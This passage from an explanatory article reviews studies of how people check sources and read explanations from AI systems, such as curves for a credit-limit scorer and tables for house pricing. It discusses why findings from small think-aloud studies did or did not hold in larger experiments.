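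Checking was also less effective in the experiment. In the think-aloud study, people who checked the sources for a wrong answer reached the right one in seven of 11 cases. In the experiment, people who checked reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Multiplying the think-aloud study's rates of checking and correction suggests that people would open sources and correct the mistake in about 41% of cases, but in the experiment they did so in under 10%.

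In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people do when an explanation doesn't contain the answer they want. They interviewed nine people about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw a chart of weights, a counterfactual, and curves showing how one applicant's score would change if a single attribute changed. For each explanation, the researchers asked four questions, including some that participants couldn't answer from it.

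All nine participants used the curves to judge which attribute had mattered most to the current score, although the curves show only what would happen if an attribute changed. One chose the attribute with "the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". The interview questions may have encouraged this by implying there was an answer to find.

In an online experiment with 316 people, the misreading was still common even though every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only the explanation recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions about weights and 16.4% of those about curves. Others had a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation couldn't answer their question and showed them one that could. When they later took the test without the chatbot, they recognised 65.7% and 60.6% respectively. Their accuracy on answerable questions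 also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4% for weights, so they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell". Yet they didn't rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand, so ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

In the interviews, people's misreadings often persisted when an earlier chatbot showed them further explanations without saying what was wrong with their first interpretation. Xuan and colleagues took this finding as established and left that chatbot out of the experiment, so the finding remains untested. The experiment shows that a warning helps, and that a warning with a better explanation helps more, but not how well the better explanation would work alone.

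### Why some findings held and others didn't

The findings that held up best described behavior the researcher observed, such as people treating the slope of a curve as a sign of importance. The claim that the incremental table would be easier to remember was a student's prediction about their own memory, made while looking at the numbers. The student hadn't yet used the table from memory for long, and a table with fewer numbers looks easier to learn. The researchers could have tested the claim in a minute by hiding the table after the third house and asking for the living area factor.

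The forecast was reasonable because the base factors appear with every house, while each separate set appears only with its own type of house. But three houses are too few for that repetition to make much difference. By the end of the experiment, people had seen 30 houses and learned the AI system's price for each, so those with separate sets had also had plenty of practice. The advantage may be largest between three and 30 houses, or after a delay of several days, but neither study tested either possibility.

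Moderators could explain the house table to students who misunderstood it, and the online study used screening questions to exclude participants who did. As a result, neither study shows what happens to people who can't read the table, who were the majority of those who tried the online version. The two students who were baffled by the table may therefore be better evidence about the public than the 222 people who passed the screening.

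Preferences may have disappeared because the experiments changed the comparison. Students priced houses with several tables, so they could say which they liked more. Online participants all learned to read the global table in a tutorial, but each then used only one version for the 30 houses before giving ratings. Their ratings didn't differ between versions, which gives no reason to expect users to be more satisfied with the incremental table if it is the only one they work with, though the students may still have been right about their own preferences.

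The four projects probably make small studies look more reliable than they are. In each one, the same researchers ran both studies and chose which themes to test, probably the ones they found most convincing. Researchers whose early findings fail entirely in the larger study may never publish both.

Someone planning a large experiment can get more from a small one by turning each theme into a prediction that could fail, then checking that the experiment measures it:

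| Early finding | Test that could contradict it |
|---|---|
| "The incremental table is easier to remember" | Ask people to recall the factors after a realistic delay, with separate sets as the comparison |
| "The extra additions take longer" | Time people while the table is in view |
| "Non-technical people can't follow the grid" | Keep people who fail the comprehension check and report their results separately |
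| "People check the sources" | Record clicks by people who work in silence and haven't received any suggestion to check |
| "People need to be told what an explanation can't show" | Give one group a better explanation without the warning |
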